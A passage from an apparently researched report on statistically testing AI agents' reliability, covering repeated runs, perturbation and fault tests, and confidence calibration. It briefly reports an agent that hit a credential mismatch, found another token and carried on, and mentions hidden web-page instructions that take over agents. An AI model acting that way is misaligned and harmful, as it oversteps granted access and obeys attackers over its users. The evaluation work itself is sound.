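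The correlation also has a weakness. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a correlation of zero, because none of the variation in its results comes from differences between tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues use a scale from clinical research on which anything below 0.5 is "poor", and this agent would fall in that category despite its high success rate. A protocol could avoid relying on either number by requiring testers to publish how many runs succeeded on each task, from which anyone can calculate both.

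The estimated correlation is also too high when there are few runs. With two runs per question, the researchers' method gives 0.43 instead of 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions. They recommend 8 to 16 runs for the easier levels of GAIA and at least 32 for the hardest. Many of these runs are needed because their estimate of the variation between questions includes some run-to-run luck, but the amount is easy to calculate and subtract. Doing so brings five of their six two-run estimates within 0.02 of the 64-run values. The sixth, GPT-4o on the hardest questions, falls from 0.43 to 0.20, so two runs are still too few for an agent that rarely succeeds.

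### Why 500 runs are not 500 observations

Five runs on each of 100 tasks make 500 results, but these are not 500 separate pieces of evidence. If they were, the standard error (the typical distance between a measured and a true value) at 50% accuracy would be 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be about ±4.4 points.

For agent A this is far too optimistic if the aim is to predict how it will do on new tasks. Its second run on a task always repeats the first, so 500 runs tell the testers no more than 100 would. For agent B the calculation is right, because each run is a fresh toss of a coin. Most agents are in between. If r is the within-task correlation and K the number of runs per task, the results are worth

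total runs / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

independent observations. With r = 0.5, the 500 runs count as 500/3, or about 167, and the interval widens to ±7.6 points. With the lowest and highest correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, they would count as about 226 and 122.

Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task and then calculating the standard error from the task averages. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the error. Miller's method avoids this, and *evalci* also avoids it by resampling whole tasks with all their runs.

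Dividing by the total number of runs is an easy mistake to make. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that does this. The formula would give an interval of ±1.6 points for GPT-5's score of 62.3% on GAIA's 53 easiest questions, with 64 runs of each. The interval in their results is ±9.4 points, which evidently comes from another calculation. A tester who copied the formula would claim about six times the precision that the researchers do.

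Related tasks cause the same problem. Miller found that error bars on DROP, a reading test in which several questions share a passage, were three times as wide once he took the shared passages into account. In a reliability test, five rewordings of one refund request are also closely related, so testers should group them with the original.

### More tasks or more runs?

The error in estimated accuracy has two parts. With n tasks and K runs of each, its variance is

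variation between tasks / n + variation between runs / (n × K)

If testers can afford 500 runs in total, n × K is fixed, and so is the second part. The first part shrinks only when they add tasks. For an agent with 50% accuracy and a within-task correlation of 0.5, the options look like this:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of accuracy | Repeated-run measures available |
|---|---|---|---|
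| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points | None |
| 250 | 2 | 2.7 points | Corrected consistency, pass^2 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.9 points | Corrected consistency, up to pass^5 |
| 25 | 20 | 7.2 points | Corrected consistency, up to pass^20 |

Running 500 different tasks once each is best for measuring accuracy alone, but that test could not distinguish agent A from agent B. Running each task twice could, with a small loss of precision. Further runs are worthwhile mainly when a user needs to know how often an agent succeeds many times in a row, or wants to find the tasks on which its results are inconsistent.

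Mustahsan and colleagues also advise spreading a budget over more tasks. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assume that the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, which implies a within-task correlation of 0.83. That is higher than any correlation they measured, so the advantage will usually be somewhat smaller.

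Testers often run out of tasks before they run out of money. Only 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks passed verification. For the same agent, five runs of each give a standard error of 7.6 points, and a million runs of each would still leave it at 6.9. Miller considers questions whose chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

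### Accuracy on these tasks, or on tasks like them

An airline that uses the 26 tasks as its acceptance test may object that it cares only about those tasks, which would make most of the 6.9 points irrelevant to it. Both positions are reasonable, and anyone who publishes a result should say which one they take.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, names the two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, of which the benchmark is a sample.

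Agent A solves the same 50 of the 100 tasks every time, so its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is uncertain by about ±10 points, because another 100 tasks might contain 40 or 60 that it can solve. For agent B, five runs of each task leave an uncertainty of ±4.4 points in both measures. Agent B's accuracy on new tasks is therefore easier to estimate than agent A's, even though agent B is less consistent from run to run.

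According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, error bars calculated in the usual way from a simple average are valid for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A seller could then truthfully claim a better benchmark result even though a buyer would have no good reason to expect better results on other tasks.

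AI 800-3 also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models. A simple version sets the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal to the AI system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model is "mixed" because it treats each system's ability as a fixed unknown and each question's difficulty as a random draw from a common distribution. It estimates abilities and difficulties together.

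Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. Their estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to the simple averages but had narrower error bars. The method also separates variation between questions from variation across repeated answers to the same question. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems: "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Results varied more between questions in "Penguins in a Table", as with agent A, and more on the same question in "Formal Fallacies", as with agent B.

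The narrower error bars depend on more assumptions. If difficulty does not follow the assumed distribution, the intervals may be too narrow, although NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check. The demonstration covers questions with short answers. Agent benchmarks often have fewer tasks, and a shared tool or website can make several tasks fail together, so the assumptions will need more checking there.

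### The UK institute's Bayesian alternative

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has developed a related method called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It treats evaluation data as a hierarchy in which repeated runs belong to a task, tasks to a subdomain and subdomains to a domain. Several AI models are usually tested on the same tasks. Like the NIST method, HiBayES fits one statistical model to all the results. It is intended for agent tests as well as question-and-answer benchmarks, and for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

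Suppose an airline's test contains 60 refund tasks, 37 rebooking tasks and three about lost luggage, and the agent succeeds on all three luggage tasks. A separate average for luggage would be 100%. HiBayES would pull that estimate strongly towards the agent's results on the other tasks, because three successes are weak evidence. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

The method is Bayesian. The tester states in advance which values are plausible, and the data then update that prior distribution to give a range of values with probabilities attached. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 25% correct answers, above which a model would count as dangerous. A model that scores 24.9% is hardly safer than one that scores 25.1%, and a single number doesn't help with such close cases. With a probability distribution, a regulator could ask how likely it is that the true value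 is above the threshold. A buyer could ask the same about a 95% minimum for refunds.

HiBayES takes more work than a conventional test because the tester has to choose a prior and check that the computation has settled on a stable answer. Luettgau and colleagues' comparison also slightly understates what conventional methods can do, since Miller's approach handles repeated runs without a prior. The prior is the main difficulty for a standard. Two laboratories with the same 500 results would probably reach similar conclusions whatever priors they chose, but with three luggage tasks they might not. A protocol that allows models that need a prior would have to prescribe it, or require laboratories to publish the outcome of every run so that others can repeat the analysis.

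### How much agents vary in practice

In one of the largest experiments on this question, Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperatures to make twelve agents. They ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's best and worst scores across its ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. On 500 tasks, an agent like B would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and an agent like A would have none.

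They also calculated how many passes testers need for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two passes per agent are enough to detect a five-point difference. Detecting a two-point difference takes nine passes, and a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 runs for each agent. These figures apply only to benchmark accuracy. The calculation assumes the 500 tasks are fixed, so a difference found this way may not hold on other tasks.

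An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same across runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, tested the same agent five times on 32 scenarios. The overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet the agent passed only 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *SWE-agent* (2024) found the same pattern with GPT-4. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each of six runs through a benchmark, but it solved 32.7% of them at least once.

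Other benchmarks produce less stable totals. *AgentSWE* (2026) measured an unchanged starting agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation was 4.5 on τ³, 7.8 on OSWorld, 10.4 on BrowseComp, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench. Estimates from so few measurements are rough, but an improvement of five points on TerminalBench or PinchBench would mean very little. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets planning and optimisation problems, reports only modest variation over three passes, and the largest standard deviation was 6.5 points. However, one of the three was chosen because it was the complete pass closest to the study's main results, which could make the variation look smaller.

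An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software and gives partial credit, describes an expense claim on which an agent running a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A table of best scores would have shown it as equal to an agent running Claude Opus on this task. An agent running Doubao, a ByteDance model, was consistent but scored only 0.10 in each of its three runs.

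Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task in depth, as a company might before choosing an agent. The agents had to improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They tested six pairings of a scaffold with a model and ran each 52 times. They scored each finished program by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. The scores of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across its runs, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Almost none of the variation between runs came from scoring, since retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002 at most in the cases they checked.

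A company that had tried each pairing three times would have ranked the weaker of two higher in 28% to 44% of comparisons. It would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each to tell them apart. But keeping the best of three programs that followed the task's rules still gave a median gain of 0.0081 over a single attempt, nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

Some leaderboards already require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1 accepts only entries with at least five public runs per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare coding agents. With five runs per task, anyone can calculate pass^5 and a corrected consistency score if the benchmark has enough tasks. A company with a single task of its own can get a good program from five runs, but will seldom be able to tell which agent is better.

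## Changed conditions: testing whether success survives rewording, altered tools and faults

An agent that approves the same refund in twenty identical runs may still refuse it when the customer asks for "my money back" instead of "a refund". A perturbation test can reveal this failure, which identical runs would miss, by comparing the agent's accuracy with and without such a change.

Testers need several runs in both conditions. Agent B, which has a 50% chance of success on every task, would get a different result on about half the tasks in a second pass even under the same conditions.

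### Rewording the request

Testers can have a language model write the paraphrases, as Rabanser and colleagues did with GPT-4o. They defined four styles: mild, medium, strong and "naturalistic", a hurried style that they used for their published scores. They generated the paraphrases once and stored them. On τ-bench, they also told the simulated customer to keep using the same style in later messages.

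A paraphrase can change the task without changing the correct answer. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A GPT-4o rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) has a stricter rule that a paraphrase must keep the same intent and constraints, with no requirement added or removed.

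A second language model can apply such a rule to thousands of texts, but people should check a sample. In *Brittlebench* (2026), three experts labelled 35 samples for each pairing of a benchmark with a risky change, such as typos. People don't always agree that two texts are equivalent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), raters compared instructions that reviewers had already accepted as paraphrases, and rated their equivalence at only 76 out of 100 on average. Those instructions were for models that grade answers, but requests to agents are no easier to compare. For the airline, testers could show staff each version separately, ask what change to the booking it requires, and drop any paraphrase that leads to a different answer.

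"Medium intensity" has no fixed meaning. Rabanser and colleagues use "medium" for rewording that reorders information, restructures sentences and shifts the perspective. Gupta's ReliabilityBench uses the term in two ways. In its formal definition, medium perturbations add reordering and irrelevant information to synonyms, and only heavy ones include paraphrases and customers who correct themselves. In its experiments, medium perturbations also include paraphrases and self-correcting customers.

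To run the same rewording test, two laboratories would need the same list of permitted edits and the same number of edits per request. Ideally they would also share the finished texts, because a language model seldom writes the same paraphrase twice. Matching the number of changed characters would not be enough, because edits that test different things can score almost the same. In *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), paraphrases had an average edit distance of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and inserted irrelevant sentences averaged 0.49. The choice of model also matters. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used an older model to add typos because stronger ones tended to correct the typos silently or refuse to add them.

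### Changing the tools and the data

The airline's database may return `reservation_id` one week and `reservationId` the next, list the price before the departure time, or write 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Testers can simulate such changes with a software layer between the agent and the database. The layer uses fixed rules to alter what the agent reads and translate its calls back, so the database itself stays the same. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) distinguishes between changes to a tool's description, its parameter names, and the list of available tools.

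Software can do much of the checking here. Testers send a known correct sequence of calls through the altered interface and confirm that the database ends up in the right state. This test does not show whether the agent could have understood what it read. If 2026-05-06 becomes 05/06/2026, for example, some readers will take it to mean 5 June, so a person has to look for new ambiguities.

Tests that alter an agent's tools should also leave the customer's request unchanged. On GAIA, the Princeton study's environment condition put the question in lower case, spelled out its date and added "Please" and "Thank you", so a drop in accuracy could come from the wording or from the tools.

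Princeton's levels are fairly specific for this kind of change. The mild level changes the naming style. The medium level also changes date, time and number formats and the structure around each reply, and the severe level adds abbreviations such as `flt_no` and irrelevant content. To run the same test, two laboratories would still need the exact replacement for every field and a rule for handling old names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), an agent that used an old name got an error. If another laboratory accepted old names, the same agent would score higher there.

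Some changes don't alter the correct outcome but require the agent to learn something. In *StressWeb* (2026), some buttons on a website work only with a double click. The agent is told this in one version and has to discover it in another. This is worth testing, but a failure may mean that the agent explores badly, which is a different problem from relying on a field's name. A protocol should report the two kinds of failure separately.

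### Injecting faults

To test how an agent handles faults, software intercepts the agent's calls and returns a timeout, a malformed reply or a failed login instead of the real response. Ideally, testers can reproduce the schedule of faults exactly by reusing its seed (the starting number for the random choices). The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also has a setting that passes every call through unchanged, so testers can check that the injector itself causes no problems.

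Tests with similar fault rates can be very different. Gupta's medium setting makes 17.5% of calls fail, close to Princeton's 20%. But half of Gupta's faults are incomplete, reformatted or out-of-date data, while 90% of Princeton's are plain errors such as timeouts. Princeton's published pseudocode also retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything. If the runs followed it exactly, the agent would see a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In the accompanying text, the agent does the retrying, so the actual runs may have differed from the pseudocode, but a second laboratory could not tell which version to copy.

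With a fixed fault rate per call, tasks with more calls tend to have more faults. At a rate of 17.5%, the chance of at least one fault is 32% for a task with two calls and 62% for a task with five.

Testers can instead inject one fault at a set point. Zhou and colleagues always do so at the first call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) does so at the first suitable call from the middle of the conversation onwards. Some agents never made a suitable call, so faults that needed a particular tool occurred in only 71% to 74% of trials. The researchers excluded trials in which no fault occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. That is reasonable for studying recovery, but two agents may then be scored on different sets of tasks.

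The correct outcome is harder to keep constant when a test adds faults than when it rewords the task. After a timeout, the agent can try again and still issue the refund. If the provider has suspended the account, one of the faults Gupta lists, the agent should stop and tell someone. Researchers disagree about failed logins. Zhou and colleagues give full credit to an agent that retries with the right tool, while *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) classes a denied permission as something an agent should usually not retry. The difference matters in practice, because the PocketOS agent met a credential mismatch, found another token and carried on. A protocol has to state the right response to every fault and show that the agent has a permitted way to carry it out.

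For silent faults, testers also have to establish whether the agent could have noticed. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) suppressed a change to a reservation while the tool still reported success. An agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In 44 of 1,191 runs with this and three other faults, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those 44 runs. In the other 27, the agent had not checked in time, which is a different failure from ignoring evidence.

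A definition of medium fault intensity has to specify the mix of fault types, where or how often faults occur, how many attempts each fault lasts, and whether the scaffold or the test harness retries before the agent sees the error.

### What the capped ratio measures

The usual score for all three kinds of change is

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that succeeds in 80 of 100 baseline runs and 72 of 100 runs with reworded requests scores 0.90 (72 divided by 80). Scores are capped at 1, so an agent that does better under the changed conditions gets no extra credit.

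The cap also makes the score too low on average. Suppose rewording has no effect on an agent whose true accuracy is 80%. In 100 independent runs under each condition, it might succeed 84 times at baseline and 78 times after rewording, which gives 0.93. If the counts are reversed, the ratio is 1.08 and the cap cuts it to 1. Because chance can pull the score below 1 but not above it, this fully robust agent scores about 0.97 on average. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many runs. Agent A, which always solves the same tasks, would score exactly 1 if rewording had no effect on it. The score therefore penalises inconsistent agents a second time.

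The problem grows when baseline accuracy is low. If true accuracy is 20% in both conditions and each condition is run 100 times, the average score is about 0.90. A low baseline also makes real losses look larger. A fall from 10% to 5% gives a score of 0.50, while a fall from 90% to 85% gives 0.94, although the agent loses five tasks in a hundred both times. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined.

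Zheng and colleagues subtract one accuracy from the other instead. The difference has the opposite weakness, since an agent that falls from 10% to zero no longer solves any tasks, yet its accuracy drops by only ten percentage points. Neither number is enough to tell whether the agent still solves the same tasks. If agent A solved its usual 50 tasks at baseline and the other 50 after rewording, its ratio would be 1.

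A protocol can avoid most of this by requiring testers to report both accuracies, the results for each task, and an uncapped ratio or difference with a confidence interval. Without a cap, testers could also see when the ratio is well above 1, which may mean that their paraphrases are giving away part of the answer.

### The average and the worst wording

Suppose the airline's agent succeeds 80% of the time across five wordings of the refund request. It may succeed 80% of the time with each wording, or always with four and never with the fifth. In the second case, customers who use the fifth wording will never get their refund, however often they repeat it.

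Robots that follow commands in everyday language also show such gaps. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), a robot model succeeded in all 50 runs with "fire up the stove" but in only 3 of 50 (6%) with "turn on the stove". Reporting only the 53% average would leave out this difference.

A worst-case score measures success on the worst variant of each task, and it needs many more runs than an average score. If an agent has an 80% chance of success with each of five wordings and testers run each wording once, the agent will fail at least one run on about 67% of tasks. Even with ten runs per wording, the lowest of the five success rates will average about 65%, although all five wordings are equally hard. Testers can remove this bias by using half the runs to pick the worst wording and the other half to measure it. They also have to keep the number of variants constant, because the lowest of twenty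 results will usually be lower than the lowest of five.

### How much agents lose

Findings on rewording vary widely. Gupta tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, running each combination of conditions twice. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% (155 to 141 of 160 runs) at medium perturbation intensity. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 160 runs cover only 20 tasks and the models are old. The full experiment of 1,280 runs cost less than $10, so a small perturbation test is affordable.

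Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 single-request tasks and found that typos and paraphrases caused losses below 5%. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), rotating between three prepared wordings lowered success only from 33% to 30% over 64 episodes. Some agents in the Princeton study had large losses on GAIA, which suggests that how easily a task can be misread matters at least as much as the paraphrase.

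Zhang and Guo used 1,530 maths and general-knowledge questions and about 11,150 variants to compare rewording (paraphrases and synonyms) with changes in layout, order and irrelevant context. Rewording changed the agent's answer more often, by 19.7 percentage points after matching for edit distance. They counted changed answers whether or not the original answer was right, so the figure does not measure lost accuracy. A small model wrote the paraphrases, while fixed rules made the other variants, so some of the gap may come from paraphrases that altered the question.

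In Zhou and colleagues' tests, misleading tool names and descriptions cut accuracy by roughly 40%, and runtime errors cut it by roughly 30%. These losses were far larger than in the Princeton study, where most agents kept nearly all their accuracy under faults. The results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues put a fault in every test and mostly used small open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

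Gupta's comparison of fault types shows how easily a small test can mislead. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs (98.75%) with timeouts alone and 75 of 80 (93.75%) with rate limits alone, where requests are refused because there are too many. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the difference is only four runs.

There is better evidence that agents find wrong data harder to handle than obvious errors such as timeouts. In Zheng and colleagues' 15,456 tests of seven models, altered tool outputs were the main cause of lost accuracy. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded real tool responses and replayed them with 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77, and most failures came from agents confidently using incorrect data. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised success on timeouts to 100%, from as low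 as 30%, but success with out-of-date data stayed at 30% or 40% whatever fix they tried. A few lines of retry code in the scaffold can therefore raise the score on a fault test made up mostly of timeouts without helping the agent notice incorrect data.

Testing each change separately does not predict what happens when several occur together. Zheng and colleagues found that combined changes produced failures that the results of separate tests did not explain. A protocol needs to test both single and combined changes if the agent will face both.

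### Why fixed variants wear out

Once the paraphrases and renamed fields are public, developers can train on them or adjust a scaffold to handle exactly those cases. The score then rises even if the agent would still fail on a new wording. Rabanser and colleagues instead recommend benchmarks that generate new variants from parameters.

For the refund task, such a generator would start from a template with slots for the customer, flight, fare and date. Code would compute the correct outcome from those values and the airline's policy. Published rules would specify which wordings, field names, date formats and fault schedules the generator may combine, and how many of each make up medium intensity. A seed would determine the choices within those rules, so two laboratories with the same seed and software version would get the same test.

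The seed has to stay secret until the test is over. Zheng and colleagues sampled their tools with a published seed, and Zhang and Guo derive their seeds from the text of each question. Both methods let others reproduce the work, but they also let a developer generate the test in advance. A tester could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before the test and the seed itself afterwards. Anyone could then regenerate every case and confirm that the tester had not changed the seed after seeing the results. Each seed would be used for only one round, because testing a hosted model sends the cases to the company that runs it.

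Paraphrases written by a language model do not fit this scheme neatly, because reusing a seed does not guarantee the same text. Testers could prepare and check a large pool of paraphrases in advance, keep it private, and use the seed to select from it.

Developers could still train on the generator's output, but this is not necessarily cheating, because it can improve how agents handle other kinds of change. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on altered requests and tool descriptions, and this closed about 27% of the accuracy gap under runtime errors, which the training had not included. But a generator that produces only a few types of change would reward narrow skills, so testers should keep some types out of the published examples and add new ones over time.

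### Where natural variation ends and attack begins

One of Zhou and colleagues' perturbations adds a rival tool whose name suggests that it is fast or cheap, and gives the correct tool a misleading description. The same wording could be a careless supplier's mistake or an attack by a supplier who wants the agent's business.

It is useful to distinguish natural variation from attacks by how the tester chose the variants. A tester who draws five paraphrases from ordinary language and reports the worst result is measuring natural variation, while one who tries thousands on the agent and keeps those that make it fail is doing what an attacker would do. But instructions hidden in a web page to take over the agent are attacks however the tester finds them.

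One score should not combine natural changes with attacks. Typos and timeouts occur at rates that don't depend on the agent's weaknesses, so an average over them can predict performance. Attackers, however, look for weaknesses and repeat what works. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time under natural changes and 10% under attack. A test with nine natural cases for every attack would give a score of 86.5%, and an even mix would give 52.5%. The airline could not use either score to predict how the agent will perform on a normal day or during an attack. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their robustness score.

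### Nobody knows how often these changes happen

A sceptic can object that any mix of perturbations is arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues tie each of their 22 types of perturbation to a reported software problem or a published study, which shows that such failures happen but not how often. Rabanser and colleagues say that agents have no fixed distribution of demands from which to calculate a failure rate.

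An airline can sample its own logs to estimate how often its agent meets each condition. Suppose 90% of requests arrive under normal conditions, 8% contain typos or unusual wording, and 2% meet a tool fault. If the agent's accuracy in those conditions is 80%, 75% and 40% respectively, its expected accuracy is 78.8%. An airline with less reliable servers could apply its own frequencies to the same three test results. The protocol therefore doesn't have to specify one mix of conditions, as long as testers report the results for each condition separately.

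For this, the logs need to contain the customers' original words, every tool call and reply, and the version of each tool. The airline needs a legal basis for using them and has to remove personal data without correcting typos. It also needs a random sample that includes busy days and outages, and people to label what each customer wanted. Out-of-date data rarely produce an error message, so someone has to compare a sample of tool replies with the true records.

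Even good logs omit customers who gave up and phoned instead, and existing users may have learned which wordings work. Detecting rare faults requires large samples. If a fault never appears in 3,000 randomly chosen calls, it could still affect up to about one call in 1,000. A standard that covers more than one company would require several companies to contribute logs, or at least counts made with the same definitions, and to update them as their tools and customers change.

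## Stated confidence: testing whether an agent knows when it will fail

An airline that expects its agent to succeed on 78.8% of requests still doesn't know which requests will go wrong. If the agent could tell which ones, it could stop before issuing a refund and pass the request to staff. Five Princeton University researchers wrote in their response to NIST that an agent cannot escalate appropriately if it cannot tell when it is likely to fail. Testing this ability requires a confidence value for each run, the run's outcome, and a rule for comparing the two.

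### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the agent for its probability of success before it starts, while it works or after it finishes. A low estimate before the task can stop the agent from starting, but afterwards it can only send the finished work for review, which is too late if the agent has already paid out a refund. Rabanser and colleagues ask afterwards, so their predictability scores apply to the review of finished work.

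Asking an agent for its confidence during the task produces several numbers per run, and *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lists three ways to reduce them to one: take the last, the average or the lowest. If an agent reports 90%, 40% and 80% at three steps, the three rules give 80%, 70% and 40%. An airline that accepts work at 75% or above would accept this run under the first rule and reject it under the other two.

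Testers can also get a confidence value without asking the agent for one. They can run the task several times and use the share of runs that agree, but this multiplies the cost and fails if the agent makes the same mistake every time. If the provider reveals the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, testers can use those. They can also train a separate model to predict success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses a simple model with features of the whole run as input, and reports better results than rival methods on eight benchmarks.

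These methods can give different results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared some of them on single questions, after setting aside the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, 36.9% of the model Qwen-7B's remaining answers were wrong when confidence was measured by average token probability, and 27.1% when the model checked its own answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 44.4% and 39.5%. Adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities gave a lower error rate on TruthfulQA than either method, at 37.5%.

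The protocol has to specify how to obtain the agent's confidence score, when to ask for it, and the exact wording of the question. If it required only "a confidence score", each developer could pick the method that suited its agent.

### Three measures and what each one misses

To measure calibration, testers sort the runs into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of runs that succeeded, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of runs:

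calibration error = Σ (runs in bin / all runs) × |success rate in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. Statisticians call this the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to the outcome gets 0.5.

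The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues separately subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better.

The table applies the three measures to four invented agents with 100 runs each.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Accuracy | 1 − calibration error | Discrimination | 1 − Brier score |
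|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Always 80% | 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| D | Always 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| E | 90% on 80 runs (72 succeed), 40% on 20 runs (8 succeed) | 80% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| F | 99% on the same 80 runs as E, 90% on the other 20 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Agents C and D have perfect calibration, but their confidence doesn't help decide which runs to check. D gets the higher Brier-based score only because it succeeds more often. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) points out that always forecasting the success rate p gives almost no calibration error and a Brier score of p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1.

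Agent E's stated confidence helps distinguish its successes from its failures, yet its Brier-based score is lower than D's. The airline might still prefer D. If staff took over E's 20 low-confidence requests, E would succeed on 90% of the rest, while D succeeds on 95% of all requests. But that advantage is in accuracy, which the airline can read from the accuracy column.

Agent F ranks its runs exactly as E does but reports inflated confidence. After a trial period, the airline could learn that "90%" from F means 40% and adjust. It could not correct agent C this way, because C reports the same number for every request.

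Testers can remove most of the effect of accuracy by dividing the Brier score by p(1 − p) and subtracting the result from 1. This score, which weather forecasters call a skill score, is 0 for C and D, 0.25 for E and −0.10 for F, whose inflated confidence is a worse predictor than a constant 80% would be. Reporting it next to calibration and discrimination would make it much harder to mistake a more accurate agent for one that is better at predicting its own failures.

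### Choices that change the result

The number of bins can hide a calibration error or create one. Suppose an agent reports 81% confidence on 50 runs and succeeds on all of them, then reports 89% on another 50 and succeeds on 35. With ten bins, all 100 runs fall between 80% and 90%, where average confidence and success rate are both 85%, so the calibration error is zero. Twenty bins separate the two groups, and the error is 0.19. But narrower bins contain fewer runs, so chance can create an apparent error. If an agent reports 80% and succeeds 80% of the time, a bin with only five of its runs will show an average gap of 0.13 between confidence and success rate by chance.

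Ties matter because agents tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI systems each judged 750 medical cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and GPT-5.4-mini used the most, with 36. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula for discrimination gives no credit for ties, although they describe it as equivalent to the AUROC. Followed literally, it would give agent E a score of 0.54 instead of 0.75, and agents C and D a score of zero.

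Missing answers need a rule as well. Chatrath and colleagues treat a missing confidence value as 0%, while Hathidara treats it as 50%.

Discrimination is harder to measure in more accurate agents because they fail less often. With five runs of each of τ-bench's 26 verified airline tasks, an agent with 95% accuracy would fail only six or seven times, perhaps all on the same one or two tasks. If it never failed, discrimination would be undefined. Wrong answer keys make correct agents look overconfident, and they distort results more when accuracy is high because they can account for most of the recorded failures.

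Hathidara's study calculates discrimination in several ways to account for repeated runs. Agent A from the earlier sections always solves the same 50 tasks, so its confidence only has to separate those tasks from the ones it fails. Agent B succeeds half the time on every task, so its confidence would have to separate good attempts from bad attempts at the same task. A single AUROC over all runs mixes these two abilities, and an airline with an erratic agent needs the second.

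Confidence collected at every step is also harder to interpret, because long runs fail more often. In Hathidara's recorded runs from three simulated environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86. In two of the three environments, it did better than the stated confidence of an agent trained to predict its own success. Testers who ask for confidence during a task should therefore compare runs at the same step.

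### Agents are overconfident, before and after the task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large software changes. One copy of the model did each task, and another estimated the chance of success. For estimates made before the task, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it. For estimates made afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. In a further condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

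The table gives the average estimate in each condition, with discrimination in brackets.
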